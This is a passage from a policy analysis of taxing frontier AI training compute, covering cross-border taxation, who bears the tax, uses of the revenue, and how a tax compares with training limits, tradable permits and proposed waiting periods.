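A government can remove the tax advantage of moving training abroad by taxing a developer's training wherever it takes place. An American company would then owe the same tax on a training run in Abu Dhabi as on one in Texas. American law already discourages foreign research more mildly, by making companies wait longer to deduct its cost than they would for domestic research.

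An American developer could escape a worldwide tax only by ceasing to be an American company. That would be difficult for a company with thousands of employees in San Francisco and contracts with the federal government, and an exit tax could make it harder. A new company could easily choose another country from the start. A worldwide tax would therefore be more effective at keeping today's leading developers within its reach than the companies that succeed them, and foreign developers would gain customers in the meantime.

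If several countries taxed the same developer, they would need to decide what share of its training each could tax. Marion and Muehlegger (2018), in *Tax compliance and fiscal externalities*, studied a tax divided in this way. American lorry firms that cross state lines owe diesel tax to each state on a share of their total fuel use, so a firm that under-reports its total pays less to all of them. If one state raises its rate, it keeps the extra revenue, but its neighbours also lose revenue to the extra evasion. This can lead smaller states to want higher rates. Countries that divided up a training tax would have the same problem unless they agreed on a common rate and audited each developer jointly.

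### Charging imported AI services

A tax on American companies' training worldwide doesn't reach a Chinese or French developer that sells to Americans. The US government could charge for the untaxed training when the developer's model enters the American market, as the European Union does for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods. The EU's charge has applied since 1 January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions. Under amendments adopted in 2025, importers start buying certificates for their 2026 goods in February 2027. As of December 2026, importers were accruing charges but had not yet paid any, and it was too early to measure the effect on trade or emissions.

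For AI, the charge would have to spread the tax on one training run over many sales. Suppose a foreign developer trains a model the size of Grok 4, for which an American company would owe $500 million, and makes 40 percent of its sales in the United States. A charge proportional to those sales would be $200 million. The EU gives importers credit for a carbon price they have already paid abroad. A similar American credit would encourage other countries to tax training themselves, because the money would otherwise go to the US government.

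Training compute would be harder to measure than emissions from steel. A steelworks emits carbon with every tonne it makes, so an inspector who missed last month's production can visit next month. A training run may be over before anyone abroad has heard of the model, and the developer keeps most of the records, so outsiders can only estimate the compute used. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o would imply a tax of $10 million to $50 million, and its estimate for Sora Turbo a tax of $1 million to $100 million. The EU uses default values when importers can't document their emissions. An AI tax could do the same and charge for the top of the estimated range unless the developer proved a lower figure.

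That would put pressure on companies that want American customers, but it wouldn't affect a military laboratory or a developer that sold only in its own country. There is also no sale to tax when a developer lets anyone download the weights, as DeepSeek does. A government could charge the American companies that run such a model, but it would have to decide how much of the original training each company should pay tax on.

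### The United States, its allies and China

Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind American ones and keep up their current pace whatever the Americans do. Suppose also that training outside the taxing countries costs American developers 20 percent more, and that allies control every foreign site those developers could use. The table shows how many months a tax would then delay the world's most capable model, with an elasticity of 1 and fivefold growth in compute.

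| Who taxes what | 100% tax | 300% tax | 1,000% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alone, training on its territory | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| US alone, American developers' training anywhere | 5.2 | 6 | 6 |
| US and allies, training on their territory | 5.2 | 6 | 6 |
| A group including China, all training | 5.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |

If China doesn't adopt a similar tax, an American tax can't delay AI development by more than the American lead. If that lead is six months, a tax that slows American developers by more than six months lets Chinese developers reach the next level first, and a higher rate only puts the Americans further behind. The limit could be longer if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, since they would then slow down too. It could be shorter if lower American demand made chips cheaper for everyone else, although export controls would keep many of those chips out of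 China.

Allies matter more for the sites and equipment they control than for the models they train. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan make much of the machinery for producing them, so allies acting together could collect the tax from suppliers almost everywhere. China is trying to end its dependence on these suppliers. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that American sales of H200 chips, a more capable version of the H100, don't appear to have changed China's push to build its own chips. The more China succeeds, the less a tax on Western suppliers will reach its developers.

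Higher tax rates would lead to longer delays only under an agreement that included China. Either side might lose less by joining than it seems, because an equal tax leaves each developer's relative position unchanged and each government keeps the revenue it collects. But each side would have to trust the other to tax its own developers in full. Counting chips and inspecting data centres could reveal a large training run, but inspectors would also need to see government accounts to know whether the government had given the money back to the developer.

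## Who would pay, and what the revenue could do

The delay estimates so far mostly assume that a taxed developer pays the seller's old price plus the whole tax. If chip owners cut their prices to keep customers, they bear part of the tax, and developers have less reason to train smaller models. Economists call this division of the real burden the tax's incidence. In theory, incidence doesn't depend on who sends the money to the government, though Kopczuk and colleagues point out that it can when some taxpayers can evade the tax more easily than others.

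### How buyers and sellers split a tax

Suppose a unit of compute costs a dollar, the government adds a tax of 20 cents, and the buyer's price rises by b cents. The seller then receives 20 − b cents less than before. Buyers cut their purchases by εd × b percent and sellers cut what they offer by εs × (20 − b) percent, where εd and εs are the elasticities of demand and supply. The market settles where the two cuts are equal, which gives

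buyers' share of the tax = εs ÷ (εs + εd)

The formula applies to a competitive market and a fairly small tax. If the elasticity of demand is 1 and the elasticity of supply is 4, buyers pay 16 of the 20 cents and purchases fall by 16 percent. If the elasticity of supply is only 0.1, buyers pay just under 2 cents and purchases fall by about 2 percent. If the stock of chips is completely fixed, buyers pay nothing extra and the chips' owners lose the full 20 cents, because the owners want to rent out as many chips as before and customers will take that many only at the old total price.

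The delay formula from the section on prices still works for large taxes with εsεd ÷ (εs + εd) in place of ε. The table applies it to a 100 percent tax on all compute, with a demand elasticity of 1 and today's fivefold growth.

| Elasticity of supply | Delay |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5.2 months |
| 4 | 4.1 months |
| 1 | 2.6 months |
| 0.1 | 0.5 months |
| 0 | None |

A tax on all compute could therefore collect a great deal of money from chip owners and leave every training run on schedule.

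### When only training is taxed

A tax on R&D compute alone has more effect, because chips can move to other work. Suppose frontier R&D uses a fifth of a fixed stock of chips, in line with Epoch AI's estimates. A 100 percent tax leads developers to give up some of their chips, and the owners have to lower rents by 10 percent for everybody to find other customers. Developers then pay 90 cents in rent and 90 cents in tax for compute that used to cost a dollar, so they use 44 percent less of it, and frontier training is set back by 4.4 months.

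The next table shows who gains and loses from a 100 percent tax, in billions of dollars a year, if frontier R&D compute costs $95 billion before the tax and all demand has an elasticity of 1.

| | R&D taxed, unlimited supply | R&D taxed, fixed stock | All compute taxed, fixed stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, on their R&D | −66 | −56 | 0 |
| Chip makers and chip owners | 0 | −48 | −238 |
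| All other use of compute | 0 | +40 | 0 |
| Government | +48 | +48 | +238 |
| Net, before counting harm avoided | −18 | −16 | 0 |
| Delay | 5.2 months | 4.4 months | None |

In the middle column, people who run finished models gain $40 billion from cheaper chips. Frontier developers recover some of that $40 billion because they also serve customers. Chip owners, including those whose chips have never been used for training, lose $48 billion. Cheaper inference would also speed up the automation that many supporters of a compute tax want to slow.

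In the last column, the tax raises $238 billion without destroying any economic value. It would not improve safety unless lower profits led companies to build fewer chips, which would take years.

### Diesel when refineries are full

Fuel taxes offer a test of the theory. Marion and Muehlegger (2011) studied how American petrol and diesel prices respond to fuel taxes in *Fuel Tax Incidence and Supply Conditions*. On average, buyers paid the whole tax, but they paid only half of a state's diesel tax when refineries were running above 95 percent of capacity. This fits the formula, which predicts that buyers pay a smaller share when suppliers can't easily change their output.

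Picker (2011), summarizing the research, notes that truckers also paid a larger share of the diesel tax in cold months, particularly in states where many homes burn oil. A supplier who can sell the same fuel to homeowners has little reason to give truckers a discount. Under a training tax, suppliers could similarly sell chips for inference, which is the main reason to expect developers to pay most of the tax even when chips are scarce.

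The evidence is mixed. Buyers paid the full petrol tax however busy the refineries were. Picker adds that demand may also change with the season, which makes the results on refinery capacity hard to interpret. Fuel distributors can sell in another state, but a worldwide tax on all compute would leave chip sellers no untaxed market, so sellers may bear a larger share of that tax than they do of a state fuel tax.

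### Scarce chips and falling rents

For most of 2026, the market for compute looked much like the fixed-stock case. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects that year and still not have enough compute to meet demand. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them was growing about tenfold.

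Then, in November, rents dropped. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) ("Nvidia chip rents reportedly plunge by up to 40 percent") reports that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 percent within weeks. It attributes the fall to the new American export rule, which left a temporary surplus of chips in the United States, as well as to expensive financing and delays in building data centres. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. But Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters by at least a fifth, said prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising.

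The drop shows that shortages can end quickly, but it is roughly what the theory predicts for a fixed stock. The export rule removed some customers, and chip owners cut rents sharply. A tax on all compute would similarly reduce what customers are willing to pay, and chip owners might absorb much of the tax through lower rents. The comparison is loose, because the export rule wasn't the only cause of the drop and some servers went unsold.

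Supply is more flexible over several years. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A lasting tax would reduce later such commitments, so developers would bear more of the burden and the delay would grow.

### How much Nvidia could absorb

NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so equipment it sold for $100 cost about $25 to make and supply. Its operating income was $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. With such margins, NVIDIA could pay a large tax and stay very profitable.

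Nvidia's margins don't prove that it would absorb the tax. A monopolist that can make as many chips as it likes passes on half of a tax if its demand curve is a straight line. If demand has the same elasticity at every price, the monopolist raises its price by more than the tax. Nvidia would be more likely to absorb the tax if factory capacity limited its output, because a company that already sells every chip it can get, at the highest price customers will pay, can't charge more to cover a tax.

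Memory makers would probably share any loss, because chip makers would bid less for memory if they sold their chips for less. Memory accounts for 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### From cloud companies to universities

Developers would pay nearly all of a training tax at first, no matter how scarce chips were. A fixed-price lease usually doesn't entitle a developer to lower rent when the government taxes training. Chip owners would start to share the cost of the tax only as leases expired.

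Cloud companies would then be exposed, because they bought their chips at the old prices. They also have little spare cash. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both rent compute to Anthropic and have invested in it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so if a tax reduced Anthropic's value, they would lose money as shareholders as well as on the compute they rent out.

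Investors would pay much of whatever tax the developers did not pass on, because a company that spends more cash than it brings in pays a new tax with its shareholders' money. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion next year.

Customers would pay less of the tax than one might expect, because training is a fixed cost. Once a model exists, the tax on its training doesn't make it more expensive to run. Faivre and Cen warn that developers may pass a tax on by charging more for their models, but a developer that could earn more by raising its prices would have done so without the tax. Customers would lose mainly because better models arrived later, or because a competitor gave up and let the others charge more.

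Small developers would do badly under a tax with no threshold. Epoch AI has figures that show how badly.

| Developer | Revenue | R&D compute | 20% tax | Tax as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $820 million | 18% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $28 million | 54% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $37 million | 136% |

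(The tax column assumes that the developers don't cut back.) An academic laboratory with a fixed grant could buy 17 percent less compute if it paid the full 20 percent. Faivre and Cen add that taxing every kind of training would discourage companies from adapting existing models to their own needs, which can make the models work better. A high threshold avoids both problems. If the stock of chips is fixed, exempt laboratories benefit, because the chips that frontier developers give up become cheaper to rent.

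### How much the tax would raise

No one publishes total spending on frontier R&D compute, but it can be roughly estimated. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) together used about 9 percent more compute than OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If that is still true and they pay similar prices, all five spend nearly $190 billion a year. If half of that goes to R&D, as at OpenAI in 2025, the total is roughly $95 billion. The true figure could easily be $80 billion or $120 billion, because Epoch AI is very unsure how much compute Google and Meta give their labs.

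With B for that spending and sellers' prices unchanged,

revenue = B × t × (1 + t)^(−ε)

| | 20% tax | 100% tax |
|---|---|---|
| All R&D compute, elasticity 0.5 | $17 billion | $67 billion |
| All R&D compute, elasticity 1 | $16 billion | $48 billion |
| All R&D compute, elasticity 2 | $13 billion | $24 billion |
| Final runs only, elasticity 1 | $1.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

The last row assumes that final runs account for a tenth of spending, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. With an elasticity of 1, developers spend $95 billion including tax whatever the price, so the government collects the same amount even if chip owners bear part of the tax. Revenue would be higher in the first year, perhaps $19 billion from the 20 percent tax, because developers couldn't quickly get out of their contracts.

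A training tax would reduce revenue from other taxes by lowering the taxable profits of companies like Google and Nvidia, so Congress's official forecasters usually subtract about a quarter from the yield of such taxes. After that reduction, the 20 percent tax would add about $12 billion to federal revenue of more than $5 trillion. Gordon and Patel warn of a "fiscal illusion" in which voters believe that a narrow tax on AI has dealt with the national debt. But the same tax could raise three times as much a year later, because Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

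### Paying for oversight

Oversight would take very little of this money. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models. NIST asked for $73 million for 2027. A 0.1 percent charge on frontier R&D compute would cover that request.

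A charge that small wouldn't slow anybody down, so the need to fund inspectors is a reasonable argument for a fee but a poor one for a 20 or 100 percent tax. Faivre and Cen note that tobacco companies already pay fees towards their own regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. They also warn that revenue raised from AI might never reach the regulators unless the law reserves it for them.

### Paying for safety research

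Research could absorb much more. Jones's average answer of 8.1 percent of GDP comes to more than $2 trillion a year in the United States, far more than a training tax would raise. But more money can't quickly produce experienced researchers. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of the federal government's research spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, and that the usual estimates might overstate the spending's effect by 30 to 50 percent. A sudden $16 billion for AI safety would probably face a worse version of this problem, because the field is small and its researchers can also work for frontier developers.

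A government could also subsidise research inside companies. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes a tax credit for safety research, a credit for consumers who buy AI products certified as reliable, and tax penalties for unsafe development. Arbel would have the Internal Revenue Service require detailed records, because companies might relabel ordinary work as safety research.

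The best-known case for combining a tax with research subsidies comes from climate economics. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous, models an economy that can use clean or dirty inputs, where scientists improve whichever is more profitable. If dirty technology starts ahead, it attracts most of the research and gets further ahead. A carbon tax could redirect the scientists by itself, but it would have to be much higher than the damage from pollution justifies, which would reduce consumption. Consumption falls less if the tax is set mainly according to the pollution and a subsidy attracts scientists to clean technology. The subsidy can stop once clean technology is far enough ahead. Waiting is harmful because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime.

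The model supports spending some of the revenue from a training tax on safer kinds of AI. A safety subsidy could also allow a lower tax, since the tax would no longer be needed to attract researchers to safer work. How well these results apply to AI depends on whether safe AI can replace dangerous AI, as wind power can replace coal. In the climate model, a temporary policy is enough only if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. If they are weak substitutes, the policy has to be permanent, and if they are complements, the only way to prevent disaster is to stop long-run growth. A new design that was safer than today's models and just as useful would be a close substitute for them. But much current safety work studies or repairs the most capable models, so it is closer to a complement.

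The right research budget need not equal the revenue from the tax. A government should fund another $5 billion of safety research if it is worth the money, even if the tax raises nothing, and should spend the revenue elsewhere if more research would waste it.

### The double dividend

The revenue could instead fund cuts to other taxes. Many economists once hoped that this would give environmental taxes no net economic cost. The tax would reduce pollution, and the revenue would pay for a cut in income tax, which would encourage people to work. Economists called these two benefits a double dividend.

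Lans Bovenberg and Ruud de Mooij showed in *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation* (1994) why the second benefit usually fails to appear. Suppose workers spend $100 on a polluting good and the government taxes it at 20 percent. As in the earlier example with an elasticity of 1, they buy a fifth less, pay $16 in tax, and lose another $2 in value from the purchases they give up. The government can cut their income tax by $16, but they have lost $18. An hour's work now buys slightly less, so people work slightly less. A tax on one good is a worse way to tax wages than a tax on all wages, because people can avoid the first by buying something else.

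The reform may still be a good idea, but only if the pollution does enough harm. Cutting taxes is also generally a more efficient use of the money than sending out cheques, because a cheque doesn't increase the reward for working. If raising a dollar through income tax costs society $1.25, as in an earlier example, using $16 billion for tax cuts instead of cheques is worth an extra $4 billion. (That figure is open to the dispute over the cost of other taxes described earlier.)

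Scarce chips are an exception. Any part of the tax that comes out of chip owners' profits from scarcity doesn't discourage work, so using that revenue to cut income tax can produce a real second dividend. Antonio Bento and Mark Jacobsen made this argument in 2007 for pollution taxes that fall partly on the owners of a scarce resource. In the fixed-stock example, a tax on all compute would pay for $238 billion of tax cuts at no cost to the economy, but it wouldn't produce the first dividend because it wouldn't delay any training runs.

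### What carbon rebates did for carbon taxes

In *Tracking global carbon revenues* (2016), Jeremy Carl and David Fedor found that governments collected about $28 billion a year from carbon taxes and sales of emission permits. Governments with carbon taxes used 72 percent of the proceeds for refunds or their general budgets, while those that sold permits spent 70 percent on green projects.

Canada tried to win over voters with rebates. From 2019 the federal government put a charge on carbon in fuel in provinces that had no comparable system, and returned about 90 percent of the money to households. By 2024 the charge was C$80 a tonne, and a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year. Parliament's budget office found that most households got back more than they paid in the charge itself.

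Rebates didn't save Canada's consumer carbon tax. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed Canadians before and after the tax began and found in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022) that people underestimated their rebates or didn't know about them. Telling people the true amount may have reduced support, especially among Conservative voters. Mark Carney cancelled the consumer charge on his first day as prime minister in March 2025. British Columbia, which had used revenue from its own carbon tax to cut income taxes after 2008, dropped its consumer tax at the same time.

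A rebate from a training tax would be much smaller. The 20 percent tax would give each American about $46 a year, and the 100 percent tax about $140. The rebate would also matter less, because voters wouldn't see the tax whenever they bought fuel. Carney kept the separate carbon price for large industrial emitters, which suggests that a charge on a few big companies is easier to defend. But big companies can lobby against a training tax, and a $46 cheque won't persuade many voters to lobby for it.

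### When a government needs the money

A government that spends the revenue every year may become reluctant to lose it, as American states did with tobacco money. In 1998, tobacco companies settled lawsuits brought by the states and agreed to make yearly payments based on how many cigarettes the companies sell. In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a judgment over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might be unable to make its next payment to the states. More than thirty state attorneys general, whose states relied on those payments, asked for a smaller bond.

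A training tax could create the same conflict. Suppose Congress spent the revenue on health care, and evidence then appeared that the next generation of models was too dangerous to train. Banning that training would reduce funding for health care. Spending the revenue on yearly cheques to citizens would create a similar conflict, because voters would lose money whenever training fell.

The government can spend the revenue in ways that reduce the danger of becoming dependent on it. Congress sets the total fees for tobacco regulation by law, and the agency divides them among companies by market share, so its budget doesn't shrink when people smoke less. An AI regulator could be funded the same way. The rest of the revenue could go to one-time expenses, such as building a large computing centre for safety research or repaying some of the national debt.

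## A tax compared with a limit on training

The fifth premise is that no other tool achieves the same delay at a lower cost. The most obvious alternative is a legal limit on training. If the government knew exactly what developers would lose by training less, the two tools would work equally well, because the government could choose the amount of training it wanted and either write that amount into law or set the tax that leads developers to choose it.

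If the government doesn't know how much developers will cut back when compute costs more, a tax sets the price but leaves the amount of training uncertain. A 100 percent tax might delay frontier runs by one month or by ten. A limit makes the amount of training certain, but it may cost developers and their customers far more than expected.

### Weitzman's comparison

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out which mistake does more damage in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Developers give up their least valuable training first, so each further cut costs them more than the last. Let c be the slope of this marginal cost. The benefit to the public of each further cut falls, and b is the slope at which it falls. Developers' costs may also turn out higher or lower than the government expected when it wrote the law. If the variance of that surprise is σ²,

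advantage of a tax over a limit = σ²(c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Suppose the government wants to cut training by about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last 10²⁶ FLOP of that cut should cost developers $100 million, and each further 10²⁶ FLOP should cost $20 million more than the one before. These costs are equally likely to all turn out $20 million higher or all turn out $20 million lower. In units of $10 million, c is 2 and σ² is 4. The government can require the cut, or it can tax training at $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP ($1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP). The table gives cuts in units of 10²⁶ FLOP and losses in units of $10 million.

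| | b = 1 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal cut if costs are high / low | 4.3 / 5.7 | 4.7 / 5.3 |
| Cut under the tax | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
| Cut under the limit | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Average loss with the tax | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| Average loss with the limit | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Better tool | Tax, by 0.5 | Limit, by 1 |

When costs are high, developers should cut training less, and the tax lets them. But they reduce their cuts too much, because they ignore the extra harm. If b is small, this overreaction matters less than the limit's failure to adjust at all. If b is large, even a small departure from the right amount of training does great harm, so fixing the amount is safer. More uncertainty about costs widens the gap between the two tools but doesn't change which is better.

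### Does the harm come suddenly?

Calero applies this reasoning to AI. He thinks limits suit catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where a small step in capability might separate safety from disaster, and taxes suit harms that grow smoothly, such as unemployment. If models trained on more than 10²⁷ FLOP could kill millions of people and smaller ones could not, staying below that threshold would bring an enormous benefit and further cuts would add almost nothing. A tax would be a poor way to keep developers below it, because a rate set too low would let some of them cross and a rate set too high would stop much harmless training.

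Nobody knows where the danger point is. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere up to 10²⁸ FLOP. Each extra 10²⁶ FLOP then adds a 1 percent chance of crossing it, or $10 billion of expected harm, whether it is the first or the fiftieth. The marginal benefit of cutting back is therefore constant, so b is zero and a tax is better than a limit, even though the disaster itself is sudden. A limit becomes better once tests narrow down where the danger point is. Calero accepts that its location is uncertain, so he would limit how fast capabilities grow to give tests a chance to catch a dangerous ability as it emerges.

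In 2003, Richard Newell and William Pizer set out another reason climate economists prefer taxes. Carbon dioxide does harm by accumulating, and a year's emissions are less than 2 percent of everything people have emitted, so the benefit of cutting one more tonne this year hardly depends on how many other tonnes people cut. That argument doesn't apply to AI, because if a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, its latest year accounts for four-fifths of all the compute it has ever used.

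Weitzman's formula also assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about harm. In AI, they could easily occur together. If models become good enough to automate AI research, extra compute will be worth much more to developers and will probably be more dangerous too. A tax would then restrain developers less just as training became more dangerous. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that such a connection favours limits, and it doesn't have to be strong. In the example with b = 1, the tax loses all its advantage if the benefit of cutting back rises by 25 cents for every dollar the cost rises.

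This connection seems likely enough to make a limit the better choice for the largest training runs and for research that AI systems do themselves. It is much weaker for ordinary experiments, where a tax has the advantage of letting the most valuable ones continue.

### Permits that developers can trade

A government can make a limit more flexible by issuing permits for a fixed total of training and letting developers trade them. If one developer would pay $300 million for another 10²⁶ FLOP, and a rival would lose $100 million by giving it up, a sale at $200 million leaves both $100 million better off. The government can also learn what the limit costs from the market price of a permit, which is hard to do when every developer is stuck at the legal maximum.

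Such schemes, known as cap-and-trade, work well for carbon because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. Calero doubts they suit AI, since a FLOP at a frontier developer is not equivalent to a FLOP at a start-up. Trading could even make dangerous training runs happen sooner. If five developers each had permits for 10²⁷ FLOP, one could buy the others' permits and do a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a size that the frontier would otherwise have reached a year later. Carbon schemes also often let companies save unused permits, and under the same rule an AI developer could save several years' worth for one huge run. A permit scheme intended to make AI safer would therefore need a separate limit on the size of each run and strict rules on saving permits.

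The one detailed proposal for AI cap-and-trade, Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), aims to reduce energy use and help academics and small companies compete, rather than to slow risky development. It covers only inference, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on development would be harsh and would damage research. Each company would get free allowances based on how much computation it does and on a benchmark for energy efficiency, and efficient companies could sell the allowances they didn't need.

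In their model, the permit price works just like a tax. A company that uses a FLOP gives up the chance to sell the permit for it, so the company cuts back even if it got the permit free. But the model treats each company's allocation as fixed, while the proposed scheme gives more allowances to companies that compute more, which would weaken the incentive to cut back. The scheme might also reduce safety, because chips that developers could no longer use for customers would be available for training, although lower sales would also leave developers with less money for training.

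Free permits also let developers keep the money that a tax would collect. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, permits for a run the size of Grok 4's would be worth $500 million. If the government gave out permits according to past use, established developers would get for free what newcomers would have to buy. An auction would avoid this and raise about as much as a tax.

### Combining a tax with a limit

In *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976), Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed combining a tax with a limit. The government issues tradable permits, charges a fee for any pollution beyond them, and pays a smaller amount for each permit a company leaves unused. The fee sets a ceiling on the permit price, and the payment sets a floor.

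In the example with b = 1, the government would issue enough permits for a cut of 5, charge $107 million per 10²⁶ FLOP of training without a permit, and pay $93 million per 10²⁶ FLOP of unused permits. If costs were high, developers would pay the fee on some training and cut by 4.3, the ideal amount. If costs were low, they would hand back some permits and cut by 5.7, which is also ideal. A real scheme would be less exact because costs could take many values, but a well-chosen one can't do worse than a simple tax or limit. This is because the scheme becomes a limit if the fee is prohibitive and there is no payment for unused permits, and a tax if the fee equals the payment.

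Calero proposes a rising tax below a hard limit on R&D compute, which is stricter because companies cannot pay to exceed the limit. The tax is meant for harms that grow gradually and the limit for those that may come suddenly. His separate limit on individual runs also guards against cheating, because a developer would find it harder to disguise one enormous run than thousands of experiments.

He would also raise the R&D limit for a company that convinced the government it could manage faster progress safely. Unlike a plain tax on FLOP, this would give companies a reason to invest in safety, but officials would have to judge the companies' arguments.

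### The limits proposed in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation to slow it. He proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

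During a waiting period, researchers would keep using the previous model, which slows the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. A developer can't pay to avoid the delay, as it could with a tax. The wait also gives people time to study the new model. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's version lets safety and security teams use the new model at once. If a limit stopped the developer from training the model, no one could learn from studying it.

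Several researchers have estimated how much delay these measures would cause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) both use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026) considers a different rule, which would let a company use at most 15 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D (work that makes models more capable).

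| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months, to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
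| 15 percent cap on capabilities R&D | 1 year, to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. The two sets of estimates for waiting periods come from the same model, so they are not independent. Lifland's figure for the longer wait also depends on the wait applying to every improvement, however small. A law that covered only significantly more capable models would encourage developers to advance in small steps.

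Based on the first row, a tax on final runs alone would achieve little, because research continues while a run is delayed, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of a delay.

Larsen and Dean's illustrative company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D, so the 15 percent cap would cut that work by a factor of 4.3. At fivefold annual growth, the company would need about eleven months to make up the difference, which is close to their estimate. To produce the same cut, a tax on capabilities R&D would have to be 327 percent if the elasticity is 1, 107 percent if it is 2, and about 1,720 percent if it is 0.5. A government wouldn't need to know the elasticity to set the cap.

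A cap on the share of a company's compute used for AI R&D would still let the company do more R&D if it acquired more chips and used most of them for customers. The cap would also stop a company from paying for extra experiments, even if they were valuable and safe. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer such caps to waiting periods but would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

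### Deciding what is safe

A tax that exempted safety research would require separating it from capabilities research, which is difficult. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way around this problem. A company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for customers and 25 percent for work whose code and results it publishes, with few exceptions. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether the published work was about safety, because a company has little reason to spend money on advances that its rivals can copy. The drawback is that anyone else could copy them too, including developers in countries without the rule.

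The power to block a model requires the most judgement. A regulator could use it to stop a small model trained on pathogen data, whose developer would owe almost nothing under a compute tax, and could leave a large weather model alone. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects to relying on companies' arguments that their models are safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so regulators under pressure to allow progress may accept bad arguments. They may also act too late, since thieves can steal a company's methods before it has built anything regulators would block. A tax or a cap on R&D takes effect earlier and doesn't depend on anyone recognising which model is dangerous.

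Limits have the same problem with China as taxes do. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about slowing down, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and could use that advantage to speed up again later.

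### The records that both tools need

Calero suggests that limits may be easier to enforce than taxes because they apply directly to physical quantities. This is true of a limit on a few enormous training runs but doubtful for the other proposals, because a developer could break almost any of them on unmonitored computers. For instance, it could use a new model for research during the waiting period and report the computation as customer service. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, concludes that nearly all limits on the inputs to AI research need audited accounts of how companies use their compute. A tax on R&D compute needs the same accounts.

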